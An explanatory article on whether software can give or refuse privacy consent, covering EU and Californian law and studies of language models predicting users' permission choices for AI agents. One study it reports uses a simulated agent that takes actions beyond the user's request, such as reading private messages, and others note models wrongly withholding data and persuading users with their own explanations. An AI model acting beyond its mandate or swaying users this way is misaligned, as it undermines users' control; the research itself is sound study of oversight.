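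Telling Marta afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Colnago and colleagues, who interviewed people in Pittsburgh about assistants, suggested that an assistant could consent automatically but hold the data back long enough for the user to object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner reply that this is still an opt-out, and that not objecting is a form of silence.

Even if the assistant runs on Marta's own phone, the shop is a separate company and needs its own legal ground for using her data. The GDPR exempts private, household use, so it may not apply to what the assistant itself does with her data on the phone. If a provider runs the assistant on its servers instead, the provider usually has legal duties too, including explaining how the assistant makes its decisions.

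### Why software can refuse more easily

The shop has no consent whether Marta ignores the banner or her assistant clicks "Reject", so it hardly matters legally whether the refusal was really hers. The GDPR also lets people use automated means to object to certain uses of their data, such as direct marketing. Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that refusal is the only one of these decisions that software can fully automate without legal trouble.

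Existing browser tools differ in whether they accept cookies for the user. Consent-O-Matic refuses cookies and leaves the banner on the screen if it can't handle it. The extension "I don't care about cookies" can accept them to get rid of the banner. An early version of a Firefox feature refused cookies where possible and otherwise accepted them. According to Morel and Fischer-Hübner, the website had no valid consent when the Firefox feature accepted cookies.

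Automated refusal can still go against a person's wishes, especially when it cancels something they agreed to. If Marta has deliberately let a bookshop track her purchases for recommendations, an assistant that withdraws her consent because "people like her" dislike tracking would override her choice based on a guess. Morel and Fischer-Hübner suggest assistants could propose such withdrawals to the user.

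The same difference matters for phone permissions. The assistant in the 2016 field trial recommended only denials and waited for the user to confirm them, so it raised neither problem. The classifier that Wijesekera and colleagues put on people's phones in 2018 also allowed some requests by itself. If an app's developer relies on consent, such a phone could give the app access to data that the developer has no legal right to use. Some permissions don't depend on consent, though. A banking app can send account details to complete a transfer because its contract with the customer requires it.

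Researchers who build assistants have paid little attention to these legal questions. Morel and colleagues screened 1,697 papers and found 39 that described an AI-driven privacy assistant, published from 2014 to 2023. Only four mentioned legal considerations, and none dealt with consent decisions. One reason is that 17 of the papers appeared before the GDPR. The review lists only two assistants that let users take back an earlier decision, the 2016 assistant by Liu and colleagues and the 2018 classifier. Morel and colleagues found no assistants for web browsers, where people meet most requests for consent.

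### Germany's consent services

Germany has rules for software that passes on people's consent, set out in a federal government ordinance of February 6, 2025, the *Verordnung nach § 26 Absatz 2 des Telekommunikation-Digitale-Dienste-Datenschutz-Gesetzes*. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the ordinance covers consent management services, which store users' answers to cookie requests, send them to websites and revoke them.

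A service can apply to the federal data protection commissioner for recognition. According to the Swiss retailer Digitec, which publishes technology news, a recognized service must show users which companies want their data and for what purposes, and let them change their answers at any time and move to another service. The provider can't have a commercial interest in whether people consent, which would rule out an advertising company. The law firm Heuking adds that services must check every year that they still meet the requirements, and that they can lose their recognition.

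The commissioner recognized the first service in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. But websites don't have to work with any of these services, according to CookieYes, a company that sells cookie banner software. If the shop ignores Marta's service, she will see the usual banner.

A German service can signal either "yes" or "no" for a particular company and purpose. A learned preference is a poor basis for a "yes", because the ordinance describes services that manage the user's own settings. An assistant could perhaps suggest an answer for the user to confirm.

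Even when the user chooses "yes" herself, the legal effect of that choice is disputed. The ordinance covers consent to storing or reading information on a device, while the GDPR separately regulates how the data is used afterwards. In comments on a 2023 draft, the DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, doubted that such a service could also deliver consent under the GDPR. If the DSK is right, the shop could place its cookie with Marta's permission and still need another legal ground for analyzing the data it collects.

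### The Commission's proposal for browser signals

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88b would have let people answer consent requests through a signal from their browser or another tool. Under the official text, available from the Council of the EU, websites would have had to accept and respect these signals from two years after the law took effect, and makers of all but small browsers would have had to provide them after four years. Media companies were exempt, so a news site could have ignored a "no" and shown its consent banner.

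The signal could have expressed consent, refusal or an objection to direct marketing. Under the article, people could give consent by signal only "provided that the conditions for consent laid down in this Regulation are fulfilled", but there was no such condition for refusals and objections. A browser that had learned Marta's habits and sent "yes" on its own would therefore have failed for the same reasons as an assistant that clicks "Accept". Sending a learned "no" would have been safer, although the text still refers to choices the person has made.

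Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether even a deliberately chosen signal could express valid consent. Lewiatan (2026), a joint statement by Polish business chambers, argues that consent given through a browser setting can't be specific or informed if the setting sends the same answer to every website. The chambers accept that such a setting could work for refusals. EDRi's *Privacy signals* (2026), a guide from a network of digital rights groups, includes consent to one specific use of data as an example of what a signal could express.

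These positions are compatible if the two sides have different signals in mind. The weakness the chambers describe applies to a single switch for the whole web, but not to a signal that names a company and a purpose. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition of 19 groups asked for this more specific kind of signal in September 2026. Such signals would be closer to valid consent, but someone would have to choose an answer for every company and purpose, which is the work people hoped to avoid.

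In February 2026, the EU's privacy regulators, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, said in a press release that they "strongly support" the aim of reducing consent fatigue through legislation (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They mention machine-readable choices as one way to reduce it. They support transmitting people's choices, but that support doesn't extend to predicting them.

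Much of the opposition was about money. A study for Google estimated that browser signals would cut cookie consent rates by at least 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to €50 billion a year in advertising revenue, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The privacy group noyb objected that the estimate assumed a single switch to turn off all personalized advertising, which the Commission hadn't proposed.

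The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It removed the browser signal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Parliament could still restore it. According to the German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament is expected to take its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate. As of December 2026, no EU-wide law requires websites to accept consent signals. If Parliament got the browser signal restored and the law took effect in 2027 with the Commission's original deadlines, websites would have to respect signals from 2029 and browsers would have to offer them from 2031.

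Part of Marta's problem may disappear anyway. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council's position would let websites measure their audience without consent in some cases, as would the Commission's proposal. If the shop only counted its visitors for its own use, it might not have to ask her. The Council would also stop websites from asking again for four months after someone answers, while the Commission had proposed at least six months after a refusal.

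### California's opt-out signal

In California, by contrast, companies may generally sell or share people's personal data until those people opt out. The signal therefore has only one meaning, which CDF Labor Law's *Web Browsers Must Allow Users to Opt Out* describes as the consumer's choice to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. The best-known version is Global Privacy Control, a setting that some browsers already offer.

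Websites covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act already have to respect opt-out signals, but browser makers have had no duty to provide them, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act* (2025) explains. Starting January 1, 2027, every desktop and mobile browser must include an opt-out signal, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Browser makers that comply won't be liable if a website ignores the signal, as Mondaq notes.

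There is much less for an assistant to predict here, because one setting covers every website. An assistant could still recommend turning it on, but it is less clear what would happen if the assistant turned it on itself because it predicted that the user would want this. Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) quotes the new law as requiring a setting "configurable by a consumer", and the definition of the signal also refers to the consumer's choice. A company could argue that a predicted opt-out was neither configured by the consumer nor the consumer's choice.

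That argument would achieve little in the EU, because a person who hasn't answered hasn't consented. Californians have to opt out, so an invalid signal could leave the company free to sell their data. Automated refusal is therefore legally safest where the law already protects people who do nothing. Someone in California who wants the protection would be safer turning on the setting themselves, which takes only a moment.

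Morel and Fischer-Hübner point out that Global Privacy Control, the Californian signal, can't count as consent under the GDPR because it is an opt-out. A website can't treat the signal's absence as consent either.

### Agents that sign agreements

A different approach is to let each side's software negotiate an agreement, as in IEEE 7012, a technical standard published in January 2026 and also called MyTerms. According to MyData (2026), an organization that promotes the standard, each person has an agent that proposes terms, negotiates, signs and keeps a copy of the agreement, and the company has its own agent. The person's agent could be a browser extension, a digital wallet or an AI agent. By default, it asks for the basic service with no third-party cookies or other tracking.

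The standard uses contract law, but MyData states that the standard doesn't replace privacy law. If a company needs consent for its cookies, a contract signed by Marta's agent wouldn't remove that requirement. The default terms are the easy case because they amount to a refusal. If an AI agent predicted that Marta would share more and signed on her behalf, it would raise the same consent problem as an agent that clicked "Accept".

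### Whether a good prediction could be enough

The case against predicted consent applies even when the assistant predicts correctly. Consent changes what another party may do, much as signing a contract does. Marta's sister may know for certain that Marta would sign a lease, but the landlord still needs Marta's signature.

If an accurate prediction could count as consent, it is also hard to see why only Marta's assistant should be allowed to make it. The shop may know her habits better than the assistant does. It could predict that she would agree, skip the banner and start collecting her data. A rule similar to the German one on commercial interests could limit such predictions to independent providers, but then consent would depend on the provider's independence as well as the prediction's accuracy.

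Supporters of automation can reply that banners don't produce much real consent either. Morel and Fischer-Hübner cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take more than 200 hours a year. PPC Land reports noyb's claim that manipulative banners get up to 90% of people to accept, although only 3% to 10% want to be tracked.

Suppose those figures are accurate, and that of 100 people who see such a banner, 90 accept and 10 want tracking. At least 80 have then agreed to tracking they don't want. An assistant that was right 85% of the time would make 15 mistakes, so far more people would get what they wanted, even though none of them had consented.

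The figures are probably too favorable to this argument, because noyb campaigns against tracking and compares the highest consent rate with a low estimate of demand. The French cookie experiment described earlier found a smaller gap between how many people accepted cookies and how many were later satisfied with their choice.

The reply is right about banners, but that doesn't make a prediction valid consent. Many manipulative banners don't produce valid consent either. European regulators have found, for example, that a banner must offer a way to refuse on its first screen. If neither banners nor predictions produce valid consent, the law could change to accept predictions, or websites could stop relying on consent that people never really gave.

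On the same figures, a simpler assistant that refused for all 100 people would be wrong about 10 of them, compared with 15 for the one that predicted each answer with 85% accuracy. Refusing for everyone would also be legally safer.

Marta's assistant could refuse every request at first, then use its predictions to find likely exceptions. Once a week, it could show her a short list: "These three shops want to use analytics cookies, and you would probably accept." Each entry would name the company and the purpose, and the refusals would stand until she chose. Morel and Fischer-Hübner think such partial automation can be both lawful and usable. But if Marta approved all three requests without reading the list, her consent would be no better informed than a click on a banner.

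## Predicting permissions for AI agents

Marta asks an AI agent to book a restaurant for her sister's birthday. The agent finds a booking tool, which requests the date, the number of guests, Marta's phone number and her home address. The agent can find all of these in her calendar, her email and its own record of past conversations. A person or a piece of software has to decide which of these details to share with the tool.

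A personal AI agent combines a language model with a memory of the user's data and a set of tools, such as programs that search for flights or make payments. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that phone-style permissions suit agents badly. A phone app's developer knows in advance which kinds of data the app will use, but an agent works out what it needs during the task. One task can also require many pieces of data, and asking the user about each would make the agent much less convenient.

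The kinds of data agents use are open-ended too. Android has a fixed list of permissions, while an agent might need a passport scan, a note on a rent payment or the names of a child's favorite stories. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier predictors for voice assistants handled only 15 kinds of data and would need retraining for each new kind.

An agent can also be wrong about what a task requires. Tools describe their requirements in ordinary language, which the model may misread, and a tool could falsely list a passport number as required for a domestic flight.

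### Training an assistant called Mira

To find out what people would let an agent share, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US and removed two for invalid responses. On a website, the researchers asked participants to imagine living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called Mira, which would learn their preferences and then manage permissions for them.

Each participant answered 20 permission questions. A question showed a task, such as planning a weekend in San Francisco, and listed the data that Mira or a tool requested for it. For each item, participants chose one of four answers:

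- Yes, always share
- Yes, but ask me next time
- No, but ask me next time
- No, never share

In five of the 20 questions, the list included data that the task didn't need. Every question carried a warning that Mira or the apps might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Participants had also just answered questions about their privacy concerns, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful.

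On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of the items that tasks needed and "never share" for 11%. "Always share" ranged from 56% for entertainment to 22% for finance. For more than half of the items, participants asked Mira to check again next time, even though the website had presented Mira as a way to avoid such decisions.

### A language model with hints from similar users

The predictor combines two methods. The first prompts a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to act as a permission assistant. The prompt gives the user's age group, education and gender, along with how much they use AI and value privacy. It then lists the user's past decisions, each with the task, tool, kind of data and answer. For each new request, the model replies "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score. Because the request is ordinary text, the model can respond even when the kind of data is new to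 it.

The second method is collaborative filtering, which many shopping and film websites use for recommendations. It predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly in the past. Wu and colleagues used a program called LightGCN, which gives every user and every request a list of numbers. It links users to the requests they have answered and repeatedly averages each list with those it is linked to, so people with similar answers end up with similar lists. The score for a user u and a request r is:

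score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + …

Suppose Marta's list is (1, −2), though real lists are much longer. A request for her calendar, with the list (2, 0.5), scores 2 − 1 = 1, and a request for her passport, with the list (0.5, 1), scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. With a cut-off of 0, the program predicts that she would share the calendar and withhold the passport. Wu and colleagues set the cut-off so that the program was equally likely to get an "allow" or a "deny" wrong.

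Collaborative filtering can't score a request that nobody has answered. The researchers therefore left the final decision to the language model and added the collaborative filtering predictions to its prompt as further examples, such as "deny" for a tax tool that requests a social security number. They included only the most confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests, because including all of them made the results worse. The language model followed nearly all the correct predictions but also tended to follow the wrong ones.

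### What the accuracy figures cover

For the test, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always share" and "never share" answers. This left 7,563 decisions from 181 people, and 5,244 of those decisions (69.3%) were to share. They trained the predictor on four-fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question once.

The predictor matched 85.1% of the decisions. When it predicted "share", it was right 92.8% of the time (precision), and it identified 85.2% of the decisions to share (recall). A program that always shares would be right 69.3% of the time, so the predictor made about half as many errors. Based on the reported error rates, the predictor would wrongly share about 5 of every 100 items and wrongly withhold about 10.

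Most of this accuracy doesn't depend on combining the two methods. The language model alone reached 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%.

The user's own history matters more. The two approximate accuracies in the table are calculated from the reported error rates. The last column gives the share of "never share" items that the predictor would have shared.

| Past questions available | Accuracy | "Never share" items wrongly shared |
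|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

With no history, the predictor was slightly less accurate than always sharing, but it protected most of the data people wanted to withhold. One to four past questions raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Each question covered several items, so a user would have to make several decisions per question to get this improvement.

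The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions. The evaluation section shows that the predictor handles only 25.9% of cases at this accuracy and leaves the rest to the user. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 741. The introduction describes this as a "compromise on making predictions for 74.1% of the data", which could be misread as meaning that the predictor handles 74.1% of cases.

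Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at its strictest threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of cases. The language model may therefore add little for requests that many other people have already answered. It would be more useful for new kinds of data, but the test used a fixed set of questions.

A real assistant would also receive the requests that the test left out. If Marta wants Mira to ask her each time about her calendar, neither "allow" nor "deny" is the right prediction. The test doesn't show whether the predictor can recognize such cases, which made up more than half of the original answers.

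Accuracy also varied widely between people and between types of data. It averaged 97.6% for the fifth of users whose choices were predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth predicted worst. For one person, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, it was 49%, no better than chance. Accuracy was 100% for fitness goals but 59.1% for payment details, where the predictor withheld 87.5% of the items that people had agreed to share. An agent using this predictor might choose a suitable restaurant but be unable to pay the deposit.

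### Sharing data that the task doesn't need

Over-permissioning means allowing access to data that a task doesn't need, and 97% of participants did it at least once. When they mistakenly thought a task needed the data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time (30% chose "always share", and 48% wanted to be asked again next time). Even when they recognized that the data wasn't needed, they shared it 38% of the time.

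A predictor that learns from these answers will repeat the mistake. If Marta always shares her address with booking tools because she thinks restaurants need it, an accurate predictor will keep sharing it. When people wrongly thought the data was necessary, 30.2% of their answers were "always share" and 9.5% were "never share". If a predictor were trained and tested on only those two answers, as in the main test, it would share the unneeded data 76% of the time even with perfect accuracy.

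It isn't clear how much this affected the 85.1% score. The paper says that most of its analyses used only data that the tasks needed, but it doesn't say whether this applies to the predictor. If the researchers included unneeded data, the score partly rewards copying people's mistakes. If they excluded it, the score doesn't measure how the predictor performs when a tool requests too much data, which is when users most need protection.

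Some cases of over-permissioning aren't mistakes, though. The researchers decided what each task needed, and participants could reasonably disagree or not mind sharing more. People shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the task didn't need it, and many may have considered it harmless. The stronger objection is that some people shared data because they wrongly believed it was necessary, and nobody corrected them or let them reconsider.

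All the answers were also hypothetical. No agent acted on them, no data left anyone's account, and participants never saw what the predictor would have decided. The study therefore provides no acceptance rate and no direct evidence that participants would endorse the predictor's choices. Wu and colleagues describe the predictor as a proof of concept and leave its deployment to future work.

### How much a model needs to know about someone

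*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well language models can predict people's privacy choices without seeing their past choices. It gave nine models descriptions of 1,000 people's attitudes to privacy and experience with AI. The people came from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly predicted 40.4% of answers, and most questions had four or five options.

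Choosing the most common answer to each question would have matched 48.8% of people's answers. On the Mira questions, with all four answers included, the most common answer matched 54.0% and Gemini matched 42.7%. The comparison favors the common answers because the researchers calculated them from data that included the people being tested. Still, knowing what most people choose seems more useful than knowing what a particular person says about privacy in general.

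In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that people's past choices helped predict their new ones. They asked 169 participants whether they were comfortable with information being passed on in situations such as a message between colleagues. Each situation had nine versions, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Participants accepted 74% of the vaguest versions and 29% of the most detailed. After seeing a person's answers for six situations, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 72.5% of that person's answers in new situations. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%, since half of all answers were "yes".

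With personal history, many models shared less information against people's wishes but withheld more that people would have shared, or the reverse. Of the 12 models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both kinds of error for every version. The participants' answers are also an uncertain guide to what an agent should do, because the researchers had chosen situations that violated privacy norms, and some participants answered as the recipient of the information, who has less reason to object.

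*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a person's past survey answers into a short written description of that person. A language model drafts five descriptions, and another model tries to reproduce the person's known answers from each. The system keeps the best description, corrects its errors and repeats the process up to three times. On a survey about smart assistants, a model using these descriptions correctly predicted up to 87% of new answers. Across five surveys, its accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than that of a model with no personal information.

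Some of that accuracy comes from questions on which most people agree. Of 54 people, 47 found it unacceptable to share thermostat data with an entertainment service, and the system predicted 50 of the 54 answers correctly. People disagreed more about sharing sleeping hours with a fitness service, and the system predicted 41 of 58 answers correctly. The researchers also dropped neutral answers from this survey, much as Wu and colleagues dropped the requests to be asked again.

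Users can read and correct a written description, just as they can with a list of settings. If Marta saw that her assistant described her as "comfortable sharing her location with most apps", she might realize that it had learned this from settings she had forgotten, like the one for her flashlight app. But Fawaz and colleagues used existing surveys, so no participant read their own description.

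Larger models didn't help much in the study by Flemings and Annavaram, but they made better use of past choices in the one by Guo and colleagues. This is probably because a more capable model can find more patterns in a person's decisions but can't infer preferences it has no information about. Models newer than o3-mini might therefore improve on the 85.1%, although they would also get better at copying the person's mistakes.

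### When people reviewed a model's decisions

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, showed people a model's decisions about phone app permissions and let them respond. They suggest using the same approach for agents. Each of the 307 participants wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decided whether various apps should get access to data such as their location or contacts. GPT-4o made the same decisions based on that statement.

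Giving GPT-4o people's written statements raised its agreement with their decisions only slightly, from 66.5% to 70.4%. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for some people and fell by up to 33 for others. Some of the people for whom it fell had written strict statements and then allowed almost everything, or the reverse.

Each participant then reviewed up to eight of the model's decisions and the reasons given for them. In 611 of these cases, the model's decision about whether to allow access had differed from the participant's.

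| Person's first answer | Model's decision | Sided with the model | Kept their view | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 60% | 31% | 10% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Deny | Allow | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| All disagreements | | 49% | 42% | 9% |

In about half of these cases, the person accepted the prediction after reading the explanation, even though it had counted as an error. Groschupp and colleagues estimate that counting such predictions as correct would raise the model's score from 71% to 87% for requests shown without a scenario. The adjusted score comes closer to measuring the choices people endorse than a comparison with their first answers does.

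People's approval of the model's decisions doesn't necessarily show that those decisions were right, because people saw information the model had selected and arguments it had generated for its own decision. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate correct reasoning from persuasive reasoning. People accepted refusals much more readily than permissions, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read, but they may find arguments for caution more convincing in general. Researchers could test the effect of persuasion by showing some people equally well-written arguments for the opposite decision. If people accepted those just as often, their approval would be weak evidence that the original decisions were right.

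These decisions had no consequences either. There is some evidence that the answers resembled real behavior, since participants chose "allow" for 77% of 472 permissions they had granted on their own phones. The researchers couldn't check refusals this way, because Android doesn't distinguish a permission the user has denied from one an app has never requested.

### Checking need before preference

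An assistant could first check whether the task needs the data and consult the user's preferences only if it does. The booking tool would then not get Marta's address, even if she had often shared it before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, similarly recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

Some language models can already refuse unnecessary permission requests. Groschupp and colleagues' study included six clearly unnecessary phone requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while most participants refused only four. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three because they accepted plausible excuses, such as the claim that a booking app needs location because it offers a location-based service. A dishonest tool could supply such excuses deliberately, but the study didn't test this.

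Need can also be a matter of degree. A restaurant doesn't need to know about a guest's allergies to reserve a table, but Marta may want it to know. A check that is too strict makes her agent less useful, but one that allows anything that might help will let through much of the data it was meant to stop. The assistant could offer optional data separately and explain what sharing it would achieve.

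### Asking again

When the assistant is unsure, it can ask the user, but this works only if people answer more carefully than they did before. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that they often don't. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access.

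One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered only when an automatic reviewer was unsure, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| Automatic reviewer | 10 | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

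People who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most decisions came back to them. Participants in this group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never do. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but they weren't asked why.

The automatic reviewer correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action in plain language but didn't say that it went beyond the task. Yan's results therefore show that asking again is a weak safeguard when the prompt tells people nothing new.

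A prompt could read, "The restaurant doesn't need your address to make this booking." This might help, because in the Mira survey people shared unneeded data 38% of the time when they recognized it as unneeded and 78% when they didn't. But those who recognized it may have been more careful to begin with, and Yan's participants had no real data at stake.

Yan also asked participants at the end whether they were fine with each action that had gone ahead. The paper doesn't report their answers, which would have helped measure how many approvals they still endorsed.

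Asking users for permission also takes their time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, found that current systems often make users choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on automatic reviews they can't inspect.

### Letting predictions refuse but not allow

Another option is to let the assistant refuse requests on its own but share data only with the user's approval. An unwanted refusal is usually easier to reverse than an unwanted disclosure, and automatic refusal raises fewer legal problems than consent given by software.

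The error rates in the study by Wu and colleagues imply that, if the assistant applied this rule to every prediction, it would refuse about 36 of every 100 requests without asking, 10 of them against the user's wishes. It would ask about the other 64, and the user would approve 59 of those. Most prompts would therefore only confirm a correct prediction.

Groschupp and colleagues tried a milder version, in which GPT-4o could allow access only when completely confident but could refuse with much less certainty. It decided 64.3% of cases and never allowed anything the person had denied. But about 30% of its decisions were refusals of access that the person had allowed. This was only moderately better than refusing everything, which would have produced 44% unwanted refusals. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same data on which they measured the results, so the model might allow some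 unwanted access for new users.

An AI agent can fail a whole task because it wrongly refuses to share one piece of data. If an agent keeps failing because it won't share a user's phone number, the user may tell it to share everything.

The rule also doesn't correct mistaken permissions. If the assistant predicts that Marta would share her address with the booking tool, it will ask her to confirm. If she still thinks the restaurant needs the address, she will say yes.
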